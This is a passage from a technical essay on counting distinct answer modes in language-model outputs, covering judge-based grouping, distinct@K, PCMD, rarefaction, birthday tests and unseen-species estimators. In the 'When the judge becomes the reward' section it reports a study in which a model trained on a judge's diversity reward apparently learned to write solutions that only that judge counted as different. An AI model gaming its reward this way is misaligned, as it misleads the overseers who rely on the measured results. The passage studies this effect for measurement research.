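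Small errors in similarity also build up in larger samples. A hundred rewordings of the same answer, with a similarity of 0.9 between each pair, would have a Vendi score of 2.2. A hundred distinct answers with a pairwise similarity of 0.5, due to shared standard phrases, would score only 19. Like other effective numbers, the Vendi score also gives little information about rare modes.

### A language model as judge

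A language model can compare answers by following instructions instead of a fixed formula, so a developer can tell it which differences matter. To count the approaches a model uses to solve mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues defined two solutions as different if they diverge meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), how they set up the problem, or the viewpoint they take (such as coordinates or classical geometry). They ignored differences in wording, notation and layout.

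The researchers first tested whether people could apply this definition, using 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Each problem had two pairs that the researchers considered the same and two that they considered different. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labeled the pairs without seeing the researchers' labels, and each pair got two independent labels. The two labels agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the definition is much less clear in some parts of mathematics than in others. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves.

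The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It reads a problem with up to eight correct solutions, sorts the solutions into groups, and describes the main idea of each group. For larger samples, it sorts batches of eight and then sorts one representative from each resulting group. With early versions of the prompt, the judge split solutions too finely, over differences such as notation or a final check of the result. The final prompt lists differences to ignore and tells the judge to merge groups when in doubt. The prompt's wording therefore determines how different two solutions must be to count as distinct, as a similarity threshold does in the other methods.

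The judge matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, with an uncertainty of about eight points either way. It was wrong on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, but on ten of the 16 where they disagreed. That is worse than guessing, although the "correct" labels for those 16 pairs are themselves debatable. The judge seems reliable when the distinction is clear, but we can't tell much from the human labels about its accuracy on borderline cases.

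Some evidence suggests that the study's distinctions between approaches are not purely subjective. Lee and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model written plans for different approaches and built sets of 16 solutions from the results. The most common final answer was right on 58.1% of problems when all 16 solutions followed one approach, and on 64.9% when they were spread over four. Lee and colleagues kept the average quality of a single solution the same, so the improvement came from covering more approaches.

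### Telling two approaches from three

Lee and colleagues used the judge's groups to test five common measures of variety: n-gram distance, Self-BLEU (which also measures word overlap), embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and a comparison of summaries of the reasoning steps. For each problem, they built two sets of four solutions, one covering one more approach than the other, and checked whether each measure scored the more varied set higher.

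All five measures were good at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. Changing the embedding model or using harder problems from OlympiadBench made no real difference. The measures can therefore show that a model has more than one approach, but they are poor at estimating how many it has.

The test used only problems for which at least three distinct approaches led to the right answer. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each candidate problem, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tried to carry them out. About 33% of the MATH training problems qualified, compared with 49% of OlympiadBench and 0.7% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These shares are probably too low, because an approach that Qwen3-4B couldn't carry out did not count.

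### What training does to the number of approaches

The next experiment trained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with ordinary GRPO and with three methods designed to preserve variety. One of these, DQO, rewards distance between embeddings. The other two are versions of a method called DIVER, which rewards either different wording or different equations. Coverage here means the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions to the same problem. Lee and colleagues measured it on 150 problems and had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, repeat the count for the smaller model:

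| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Coverage, GPT-5.2 judge | Coverage, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| DIVER, different wording | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| DIVER, different equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Coverage fell under every method and with both judges. It also fell for the 7-billion-parameter model, and for the smaller model when Lee and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. Each of these problems has at least three known approaches, so even the untrained model used fewer approaches in 16 solutions than the verifier accepts.

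The judges disagree about the rest. GPT-5.2 ranks the equation-rewarding version of DIVER highest among the trained models, and Claude ranks it lowest. Both judges matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, but that was evidently not enough to resolve coverage differences of 0.1 or 0.2.

DIVER preserved the variety it rewarded. In the version that rewards different wording, the measured variety rose between steps 25 and 100 of training, but 80.6% of the increase came from larger differences between solutions with the same approach. The model was using fewer methods and writing them up in more ways, which a count based on wording would have shown as an improvement.

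### When the judge becomes the reward

An obvious response is to reward the number of approaches directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 3-billion-parameter model, using a cheaper judge, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It grouped the correct solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a bonus that shrank as its group grew. With $n$ solutions in a group, the bonus was $1/\sqrt{n}$, a smoothed version of it, or $1/n$. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, measured coverage as well:

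| Training | Coverage, GPT-5.2 judge (held out) | Coverage, Qwen judge (used for the reward) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Smoothed $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of $1/n$ | 1.49 | 1.71 |

All three bonuses left the model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did by GPT-5.2's count, but two of them left it with slightly more by the Qwen judge's count. GPT-5.2 had counted more approaches than the Qwen judge in the first two models, but it counted fewer in every model trained on the Qwen judge's verdicts. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge would count as different. This problem could not be seen in the accuracy scores, since all three models trained with bonuses solved slightly more problems on the first try than the GRPO model.

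This is one experiment with one small model, so it doesn't show that every such reward will fail, but it is a reason to be careful with results that use closely related tools for training and measurement. Li and colleagues, for example, report that their method raised the number of distinct answers to 5.49, against 2.08 for GRPO. Their reward comes from a classifier trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier, so some of the gain may be an artifact. Their evidence from competition mathematics is stronger because a verifier checked the results. With 128 attempts per problem, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.0% of problems on average, against 53.4% for GRPO. That is a real gain, though it doesn't show how many approaches the model used on each problem.

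### The same sample at two levels of detail

Even without training effects or judge errors, whether a set of modes looks finite can depend on the level of detail. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected 180 short instructions that might improve a prompt, such as "no filler words", for each of five benchmarks. These are parts of prompts rather than answers, but the counting problem is the same. They grouped the instructions by word overlap at two thresholds.

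When two pieces had to share at least half of their combined words to count as the same, nearly every piece formed its own group. The estimated chance that the next piece would be new stayed near 100%, so there was no sign of a limit on the number of groups. When the threshold was lowered to a quarter of the words, with nothing else changed, new groups became rarer as the sample grew. An estimator of unseen groups then gave a total of about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions.

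The right threshold depends on what the count is for, as with the colourings of the triangle, so collecting more samples would not identify it.

### What a usable count needs

A report has to state the rule for treating two answers as the same in enough detail for someone else to repeat the count. For a greedy count, that means giving the similarity measure, the threshold and the order of the answers. For a language-model judge, it means giving the model, the full prompt and the method for splitting up large samples. These choices are best settled before comparing models, since small differences between models can change with the rule.

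The rule also needs a check against human judgment, on answers to the same kind of prompt. When there are many modes, the sample should include some pairs from within groups, to find false mergers, and some from across groups that look alike, to find false splits. Nearly all pairs drawn completely at random would be obviously different, so labeling them would waste effort. At least two people should label each pair, because their rate of agreement shows how clear the rule is. If they agree on only two pairs in three, as Lee and colleagues' annotators did in geometry, the rule probably needs rewriting before anyone uses it to count. After training, the check should use answers from the trained model and a judge that had no part in the reward.

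Researchers should report the count at two or three levels of detail. For mathematics solutions, these could be broad approaches, distinct sequences of steps and distinct texts. A single count would not show that a model's solutions had become less varied in method but more varied in wording, as happens when the model goes from two approaches to one while producing more distinct texts.

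## Counting distinct answers in a sample

Once the tolerance and the rule for treating two answers as the same are set, the simplest way to estimate the number of modes is to draw $K$ answers to the prompt, discard the ones the reward function rejects, group the rest, and count the groups. If the verifier and the grouping make few errors, this count is a lower bound on the number of modes the reward function accepts. The gap between the two depends mostly on the policy.

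The formulas below assume independent draws, so each answer has to come from a separate run of the same prompt. Asking for "another one" in the same conversation changes the prompt and therefore the policy's probabilities. Sampling settings also change these probabilities. For example, a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off, the average number of distinct accepted modes in eight draws rose from 0.67 to 1.15, while the share of correct answers fell from 62% to 56%. A reported count should therefore come with the number of draws and the sampling settings.

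### The expected count

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, meaning the chance that one draw is accepted, and let $p_i$ again be the share of mode $i$ among accepted answers. One draw lands in mode $i$ with probability $a p_i$, and $K$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-ap_i)^K$. Adding up each mode's chance of appearing gives the expected number of distinct modes, usually written distinct@K:

$$\text{distinct@}K = \sum_i \big[1-(1-ap_i)^K\big].$$

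The chance of at least one accepted answer is pass@K:

$$\text{pass@}K = 1-(1-a)^K.$$

The uneven colouring policy from the first section (one colouring at 90%, five at 2% each) has an accuracy of 1. Eight draws almost certainly include the common colouring. Each rare colouring appears with probability $1-0.98^8 \approx 0.149$, so the expected number of distinct colourings is about 1 + 5 × 0.149 ≈ 1.75, out of six.

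A larger pool of answers gives a steadier estimate than one group of eight, because we can average over every possible group of eight in the pool. With $N$ answers, of which $c$ are accepted and $n_i$ belong to mode $i$, the averages for groups of size $k$ are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{distinct@}k} = \sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{N-n_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right].$$

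Suppose 32 draws are all correct and fall into three colourings, with 29, 2 and 1 answers. The 32 draws contain three modes, but a group of eight drawn from them contains only 1.69 on average. The pass@k version comes from the paper on Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns that this version fails if the $N$ samples are not independent attempts at the same prompt.

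### Accuracy raises both numbers

Raising accuracy raises both results, because it appears in both formulas. If the uneven policy were right only half the time, with the same shares among its correct answers, distinct@8 would be 1.38 instead of 1.75. Training that only removed its errors would then raise distinct@8, and the increase would look like a gain in variety.

The effect can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second policy is right only 20% of the time but uses all six colourings equally often when it is. Its effective number of modes is 6, compared with 1.23 for the uneven policy, yet its distinct@8 is lower, at 1.43 compared with 1.75. Subtracting pass@8 leaves the expected number of modes beyond the first, and the uneven policy still scores higher on that measure, by 0.75 to 0.59.

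d'Aliberti and colleagues gave five hosted models the same 480 prompts with reasoning on and off. For xAI's Grok 4.3, switching reasoning off lowered the average number of distinct modes in eight draws from 1.70 to 1.50. Pass@8 also fell, from 100% to 86.5%, while the chance that two correct answers differed rose from 0.154 to 0.364. The model's correct answers became more varied, but the count of distinct modes fell because there were fewer correct answers.

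During training, the usual confusion is the opposite one. In the same study, training with GRPO or its variant Dr. GRPO cut the number of modes beyond the first by 98% to 99% in the smallest model and by 42% to 72% in the larger ones. Distinct@8 could still rise because the trained models solved more problems at least once.

pass@K is even less informative about variety, since the shares $p_i$ do not appear in it at all. Researchers nevertheless often treat a good score at large $K$ as a sign that training has preserved alternative solutions. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics. They trained one version with GRPO and another by fine-tuning it on the shortest correct answer from each set of eight attempts. GRPO's correct solutions repeated themselves more: 43.6% of their three-word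 runs were distinct, against 51.2% for the fine-tuned version. The gap was almost the same after cutting all solutions to an equal length. But pass@32 was 96.9% for GRPO and 97.2% for fine-tuning, a difference well within the uncertainty.

Scores that close to 100% left little room for a difference to show, so Rath and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison on hard competition problems, where pass@16 stayed below 67%. Again, they could not reliably separate the two versions at four or more attempts. Three-word runs measure wording, which the previous section showed to be a poor guide to approaches, so the experiment doesn't establish that GRPO lost any. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. GRPO reduced the number of approaches their 3-billion-parameter model used, while the model's pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 27.8% and its pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%.

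### Comparing pairs of accepted answers

One way to take accuracy out is to look only at accepted answers and ask how likely two of them are to differ. d'Aliberti and colleagues call this pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

PCMD is 0.19 for the uneven policy and 0.83 for the even one, regardless of their accuracy. It carries the same information as the effective number of modes, which equals $1/(1-\text{PCMD})$.

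The estimate uses every pair of accepted answers in the sample. With $c$ accepted answers, the share of pairs that differ is

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1-\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{c(c-1)}.$$

Suppose seven of eight accepted answers are the same colouring and the eighth is different. Of the 28 pairs, 21 match and 7 differ, so the estimate is 0.25. Putting the sample shares into the first formula gives 1 − (7/8)² − (1/8)² ≈ 0.22, which is too low on average because the formula also compares each answer with itself. The pair estimate is unbiased whenever there are at least two accepted answers. The effective number calculated from it is biased, and becomes infinite if no two answers in the sample match.

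The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. In 43% of samples, all eight draws from the uneven policy give the same colouring, and the estimate is exactly zero. Eight answers to a single prompt give very little information, so d'Aliberti and colleagues average over many prompts and require at least 20 usable ones on each side of a training comparison.

Requiring at least two accepted answers per prompt can also bias comparisons between policies. If a policy is right 20% of the time on a set of prompts, only about half of them will yield at least two accepted answers out of eight, and the rest are left out of its average. If the excluded prompts tend to have fewer or more modes than the others, a difference between two policies' averages may partly reflect which prompts were counted. It is safer to compare policies only on prompts where both have enough accepted answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues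 did this with 64 new answers per prompt on two of their tasks, graph colouring and PantryPlan, and found that PCMD fell in all 30 of their Dr. GRPO training runs.

### Rarefaction

PCMD depends mostly on the common modes. To compare policies on rarer modes as well, we can ask how many distinct modes each would show in the same number of *accepted* answers. Ecologists use this method, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in collections of different sizes. For $m$ accepted answers out of the $c$ available, the expected count is

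$$R_m = \sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{c-n_i}{m}}{\binom{c}{m}}\right].$$

This is the distinct@k estimate with the rejected answers left out of the pool. Suppose policy A has 100 accepted answers, 90 in one colouring and two in each of five others. Policy B is less accurate and has only 20, split 8, 6, 4 and 2 among four colourings. A has more colourings in total, six to B's four, but a random 20 of A's accepted answers would contain only 2.8 on average, fewer than B's four from the same number of answers.

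*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) measures useful diversity by dividing the number of modes by the number of accepted answers. This correction is simpler, but it penalizes accuracy, which is the opposite of the fault in distinct@K. The ratio falls as accepted answers increase because the number of distinct modes is limited. For example, a policy that uses six modes equally often would score about 0.78 with four accepted answers and 0.19 with 32.

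Lee and colleagues' coverage figure is a count of this kind, taken at 16 correct solutions. Rath and colleagues similarly controlled for the number of wrong answers. Fine-tuning had increased the number of different final answers per problem and GRPO had reduced it, but each problem has only one correct final answer, so most of that gap reflected how often each model was wrong. When they compared exactly four wrong answers per problem, the gap shrank to between 2% and 3%.

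The choice of $m$ can decide the result. At $m=2$, $R_m$ is one plus the PCMD estimate, so it reflects mainly the common modes, and larger values bring in the rarer ones. Compare the uneven colouring policy with one that uses only two colourings, each half the time:

| Accepted answers | One colouring at 90%, five at 2% | Two colourings at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 1.99 |
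| 12 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 5.34 | 2.00 |

The two-colouring policy looks more varied up to 11 accepted answers and less varied after that. Both results are correct, but the first is more useful to a user who wants a couple of options, and the second to a developer who wants to know whether rare solutions survive. d'Aliberti and colleagues saw signs of a similar change on PantryPlan, where the ranking of two training methods could differ between eight and 64 draws, though they had only two training runs of each. Since the comparison can change with sample size, plotting the whole curve is better than reporting one point.

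Rarefaction only estimates how many modes a smaller sample would contain, so its curve always ends at the number already seen. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), which uses the method to compare vocabularies, stresses that a curve can level off before everything has been found. For example, the 43% of eight-draw samples that contain only the common colouring give a flat curve at one. Estimating what remains unseen requires other methods, such as the Good–Turing and Chao estimators.

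Equal sample sizes may not remove every effect of size for measures other than the number of distinct answers. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applied rarefaction to the entropy of the words that groups of agents used, reducing each text to 703 tokens. This greatly weakened the link between entropy and the amount of text but did not eliminate it.

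### The birthday test

Sometimes people can't sort a whole sample into modes but can recognize when two answers are the same. Arora and Zhang (2017) had this problem in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, where they wanted to know how many different faces a GAN, a type of image generator, could produce. Counting them would have meant comparing hundreds of thousands of images.

Their test relies on the birthday paradox: among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. A sample of $s$ answers contains $s(s-1)/2$ pairs. If the policy has $N$ equally likely modes, each pair matches with probability $1/N$, so the chance of at least one match is about

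$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{s(s-1)}{2N}\right).$$

The probability that a sample of size $s$ contains a duplicate reaches one half when $N \approx s(s-1)/1.39$, which gives about 365 for $s = 23$. Arora and Zhang use a simpler rule: if samples of size $s$ often contain a duplicate, the number of modes is about $s^2$. They generated a batch of images, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye.

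For two of the face generators, batches of about 400 had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests around 160,000 different faces. A third needed batches of 1,000, which suggests a million. Another generator, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, needed batches of 500 for birds but only 50 for cars. For bedrooms, the closest matches were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. Removing rejected answers before counting duplicates avoids a similar problem with language models, because a policy that keeps making the same mistake would produce many duplicates.

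The rule assumes that all distinct answers are equally likely. Arora and Zhang give the counterexample of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws evenly from an enormous number of others. Twenty draws have a 61% chance of including that image at least twice, and the rule would then give an estimate of about 400 images, however many there really are. The rule does even worse on the uneven colouring policy, where two draws match 81% of the time. The estimate there is four modes, and it would still be four if the remaining 10% were spread over a thousand colourings.

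When the shares are uneven, a pair matches with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$ instead of $1/N$, so the test measures something close to the effective number of modes. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would itself be a failure of the generator. That is a fair reply when testing whether a generator has learned its training distribution, but it doesn't help with counting accepted answers.

They also describe their estimates as upper bounds, since a better similarity measure could only find more duplicates. I would put less weight on that, because uneven shares make the estimate too low. For a given number of modes, duplicates are rarest when the shares are equal, so any unevenness makes them appear sooner. Missed duplicates make the estimate too high, and the test doesn't show which error is larger.

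The estimate depends heavily on how duplicates are defined, because the test squares the sample size. Jaruskova and Vallecorsa tested a generator of simulated particle showers in *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics Detector Simulation*. When two showers counted as duplicates if their energy had a similar shape along three axes, a duplicate was likely among 20 samples, which suggests about 400 distinct showers. When the total energy also had to be similar, it took 80 samples, which suggests about 6,400.

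If a verifier already labels every mode, there is little reason to use the birthday test, because the pair estimate uses the proportion of matching pairs, which is more informative than whether any pair matched.

### Weighting by inverse probability

None of these methods uses the policy's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability $\pi(y)$ of the whole answer. With $\pi(y)$, even a small sample can give an unbiased estimate of the number of accepted answers, including those not yet seen.

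The method gives each accepted draw the value $1/\pi(y)$ and each rejected draw the value zero, then takes the average. An answer with a probability of 1 in 50 counts for 50 when it appears, which on average makes up for the 49 draws in 50 when it doesn't. The expected value is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{accepted}} \pi(y)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi(y)} = \text{number of accepted answers with } \pi(y)>0.$$

Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, used an early version to predict how long a search program would run. His method makes random choices through the tree of possibilities and multiplies the number of options at each step. Colouring the triangle this way gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 on every attempt, so one attempt is enough. On less regular trees, the estimates vary. For one puzzle whose search took 524 steps, single attempts gave estimates from 243 to 1,107, although their average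 was right.

For the uneven colouring policy, the common colouring counts for 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and each rare one for 50. The mean is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, as it should be. The variance of a single draw is the sum of $1/\pi(y)$ over the accepted answers minus the square of their number:

$$(1.11 + 5\times 50) - 6^2 \approx 215.$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 14.7, and it takes about 215 draws to reduce the standard error to one colouring. This is a poor bargain, because 215 draws would on average show 5.9 of the six colourings anyway. The method becomes useful when there are far more accepted answers than draws:

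| Policy (always correct) | True number | Average number seen in 215 draws | Inverse-probability estimate, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at 90%, five at 2% | 6 | 5.9 | 6 ± 1 |
| One answer at 90%, 1,000 sharing 10% | 1,001 | 22 | 1,001 ± 205 |
| 10,000 equally likely answers | 10,000 | 213 | 10,000 ± 0 |

The first two policies have the same effective number, to two decimal places, and the inverse-probability count separates them easily.

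Theoretical results support this advantage. Onak and Sun (2018), in *Probability–Revealing Samples*, studied the setting in which every draw comes with its probability. According to the summary of their result in *Support Size Estimation* (2022), if no answer has a probability below $1/n$, getting within $\varepsilon n$ of the true count takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws, regardless of $n$. Without the probabilities, the best possible method needs a number of draws that grows almost in proportion to $n$.

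The estimate is unreliable when some accepted answers are very rare. Knuth illustrates the problem with an experiment that returns the value 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1,000,001 in the remaining case. The mean is 1,001, but a modest sample would almost always suggest 1. Under the uneven colouring policy, 43% of eight-draw samples contain only the common colouring. These samples give an estimate of 1.11 with no visible spread, so nothing in them indicates that the estimate is wrong. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so the method could in principle count almost everything the reward function accepts, but an answer contributes nothing to the estimate until it is drawn.

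Narayanan and Tětek (2022), in *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity*, deal with this by ignoring the rarest answers, up to a total probability of $\varepsilon$, and counting the rest. For the uneven policy, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ removes two of the rare colourings and leaves four. The number of draws their method needs depends on the chosen tolerances, not on how many answers exist. The drawback is that the count omits the rarest answers, and for the uneven policy it would fall to one with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

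### Many strings for one mode

In free text, $\pi(y)$ is the probability of one exact string. If a policy can describe each of the six colourings in a thousand wordings, the inverse-probability count approaches 6,000. To count modes, we would need the probability of each mode, which is the sum of $\pi(y)$ over all its wordings, and most of those wordings are not in the sample.

Estimating that probability from the sample doesn't work, because the average then equals the number of distinct modes already seen. If a mode accounts for $n_i$ of the $n$ draws, its estimated probability is $n_i/n$, and each of its draws counts for $n/n_i$. Its draws therefore sum to $n$, which adds one to the average.

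Eden, Indyk and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning-based Support Estimation in Sublinear Time* that the standard method tolerates only small relative errors in outside estimates of the probabilities, and that being off by a modest constant factor can ruin the result. If every estimated probability is half its true value, for example, the count doubles. Their algorithm can cope with such errors, and in tests on search queries and internet traffic it cut the error of the best earlier method by up to a factor of three. However, the number of draws it needs grows with the number of possible answers, so it loses most of the advantage of knowing the probabilities.

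The practical solution is to allow only one string per mode. The graph-colouring prompts from d'Aliberti and colleagues require only the missing digits in a box, so each colouring has a single written form apart from spacing. The probabilities must still match the temperature and other settings used for sampling, and they are not always available for hosted models. The original problem returns if a model reasons before it answers, because many chains of reasoning can end in the same digits. Switching the reasoning off would make the probabilities easy to compute, but the count would then describe a different policy, as the change in Grok 4.3's answers suggests.

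## Estimating the answers no sample has shown

Inverse-probability weighting rarely works for free-text answers. Without it, the main evidence about missing modes is how often the observed ones repeat. If 50 accepted answers contain five lunches that each appear about ten times, a sixth common lunch is unlikely. If all 50 lunches are different, the policy almost certainly has many more.

Statisticians call this the unseen-species problem. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes this question from how many species there are in total. For a language model, the first question is how many new modes the next thousand draws will add, and the second, which is much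 harder to answer, is how many modes the policy would produce if sampling never stopped.

Here, $n$ is the number of draws, $k$ is the number of distinct modes among them, and $f_i$ is the number of modes that appear exactly $i$ times. Modes that appear once are called singletons, and those that appear twice are called doubletons.

### The chance that the next answer is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next draw belongs to a mode not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the share of draws that are singletons:

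$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, set aside one of the $n$ answers and check whether its mode appears among the other $n-1$. It will be absent only if that mode is a singleton. Repeating the check for every answer finds $f_1$ answers out of $n$ that were new to the rest of the sample. If $p_i$ is the policy's probability of mode $i$, the average value of the estimate is

$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

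which is exactly the expected missing mass after $n-1$ draws. As an estimate for $n$ draws it is slightly too high. Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*, give a similar argument by I. J. Good, who published the formula after Alan Turing had devised it during the Second World War to study German ciphers.

To apply the formula to accepted answers, we count singletons among the accepted modes only. Dividing that count by the total number of draws gives the chance that the next draw will be a new accepted mode, and dividing it by the number of accepted draws gives the chance that the next accepted answer will be new.

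In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), an open-weight language model answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. Eight answers named Saudi Arabia, two Iran, two Kuwait, and one each Russia, Qatar and Iraq. The example groups answers by meaning without checking whether they are right. The three singletons give an estimated missing mass of 3/15 = 0.2, so about one in five further answers should be new.

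To compare the estimate of 0.2 with a true value, the paper assumes a population in which the six observed meanings have a total probability of 0.79 and 21 unobserved meanings have a probability of 0.01 each. The unobserved meanings therefore have a total probability of 0.21, which is close to the estimate.

With so few draws, some of that closeness is luck. If one of the two Kuwait answers had named a new country, there would have been five singletons and an estimate of 0.33. If the Iraq answer had been Qatar, there would have been one singleton and an estimate of 0.07. A single grouping error can also shift the estimate, since a reworded answer that the comparison fails to match is wrongly counted as a singleton. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate toward one half when it looks unstable. In this example, the correction changes the estimate from 0.200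 to 0.204.

### From missing mass to a number of modes

The number of unseen modes equals the missing mass divided by the average probability of an unseen mode. A sample gives a decent estimate of the missing mass but very little information about that average, so each of the usual formulas must assume something about it.

The coverage-based count assumes that unseen modes are as common, on average, as the ones already seen. It divides the observed number of modes by the estimated share of probability they cover:

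$$\hat S_{\text{cov}} = \frac{k}{1-f_1/n} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

For the oil question this gives 6 × 15/12 = 7.5. The assumption is optimistic, because rare modes are the likeliest to be missed.

The Chao1 estimator assumes only that unseen modes are no more common, on average, than singletons. The argument behind the Good–Turing formula also applies to singletons. A mode that has appeared once and comes up again becomes a doubleton, so doubletons show how common singletons are. Chao and colleagues use $2f_2/\big((n-1)f_1\big)$ as the average probability of a singleton mode. Dividing the missing mass by this gives a minimum for the number of unseen modes:

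$$\hat f_0 \ge \frac{f_1/n}{2f_2/\big((n-1)f_1\big)} = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The classic version omits the factor $(n-1)/n$. For the oil question, it gives 6 + 3²/(2 × 2) = 8.25 meanings, compared with 8.1 with the factor. If there are no doubletons, $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ replaces $f_1^2/(2f_2)$.

Chao1 is nearly unbiased when the singletons and the unseen modes all have about the same probability, however uneven the common modes are. The uneven colouring policy meets this condition because its five rare colourings each have a probability of 2%. In 100 draws, the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons are 1.35 and 1.37. With these values, the formula gives 0.66 unseen colourings, which matches the true expected number.

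The oil example doesn't meet the condition. The estimated probability of a singleton is 0.095, but the assumed unseen meanings have a probability of 0.01. All of the following totals are compatible with a missing mass of 0.2:

| Average probability of an unseen meaning | Unseen meanings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.133 (same as the seen meanings) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.095 (same as the singletons) | 2.1 | 8.1 |
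| 0.01 | 20 | 26 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 2,006 |

The usual 95% confidence interval for Chao1 runs from about 6.2 to 24 here, which excludes the assumed total of 27. The interval accounts for chance variation in the numbers of singletons and doubletons, but not for the gap between a lower bound and the true number of answers.

### Why no formula can rule out very rare modes

The probability of drawing exactly these 15 answers depends only on the probabilities of the six meanings drawn. It is the same whether the remaining probability of 0.21 is split among 21 meanings or 21 million, so we cannot tell from these answers alone which is true.

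More draws would separate these two cases. After 1,500 draws, each of the 21 meanings would have appeared about 15 times, and almost none would be singletons. If there were 21 million equally likely meanings instead, there would be about 315 singletons. But a sample of 1,500 with no singletons could still miss, say, a thousandth of the probability, and that thousandth could be spread over millions of modes.

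*Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen* (Wu and Yang, 2015) states that, without a further assumption, no estimator of the total number of modes has bounded error, because a distribution can contain any number of modes that will probably never appear in the sample. A sample can therefore support a lower bound on the number of modes but not an upper bound. The usual remedy is to assume that every mode has at least some minimum probability. Language models give no natural minimum, so a claim about the total should specify one, such as "modes with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000".

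### Forecasting further draws

Forecasting the yield of a stated number of further draws avoids much of this difficulty, because extremely rare modes will hardly ever turn up in them. Suppose we plan $tn$ more draws, so that $t=1$ doubles the sample. A mode that we expect to see $\lambda$ times in the first $n$ draws has a probability of about $e^{-\lambda}$ of being absent from them, and of $1-e^{-t\lambda}$ of appearing in the next $tn$. Multiplying the two and expanding gives

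$$e^{-\lambda}\big(1-e^{-t\lambda}\big) = t\,\lambda e^{-\lambda} - t^2\,\frac{\lambda^2}{2!}e^{-\lambda} + t^3\,\frac{\lambda^3}{3!}e^{-\lambda} - \dots$$

The quantity $\lambda^i e^{-\lambda}/i!$ is the probability that the mode appears exactly $i$ times in the first sample. Adding up over all modes therefore gives the expected values of $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on, and replacing these with the observed values gives the Good–Toulmin forecast:

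$$\hat U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

The first term is the Good–Turing rate multiplied by the number of new draws. The later terms adjust for changes in the rate as sampling continues. Corbet caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. For another two years of collecting, the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

The forecast is nearly unbiased for $t$ up to 1. For larger $t$, the powers of $t$ grow so fast that the common modes dominate the result. In the oil example, the Saudi Arabia group has eight answers and contributes $-t^8$. With 30 more draws ($t=2$), the forecast is 6 − 8 − 256 = −258 new meanings.

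Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, fix this by stopping the series at a random term $L$ and averaging over the possible stopping points:

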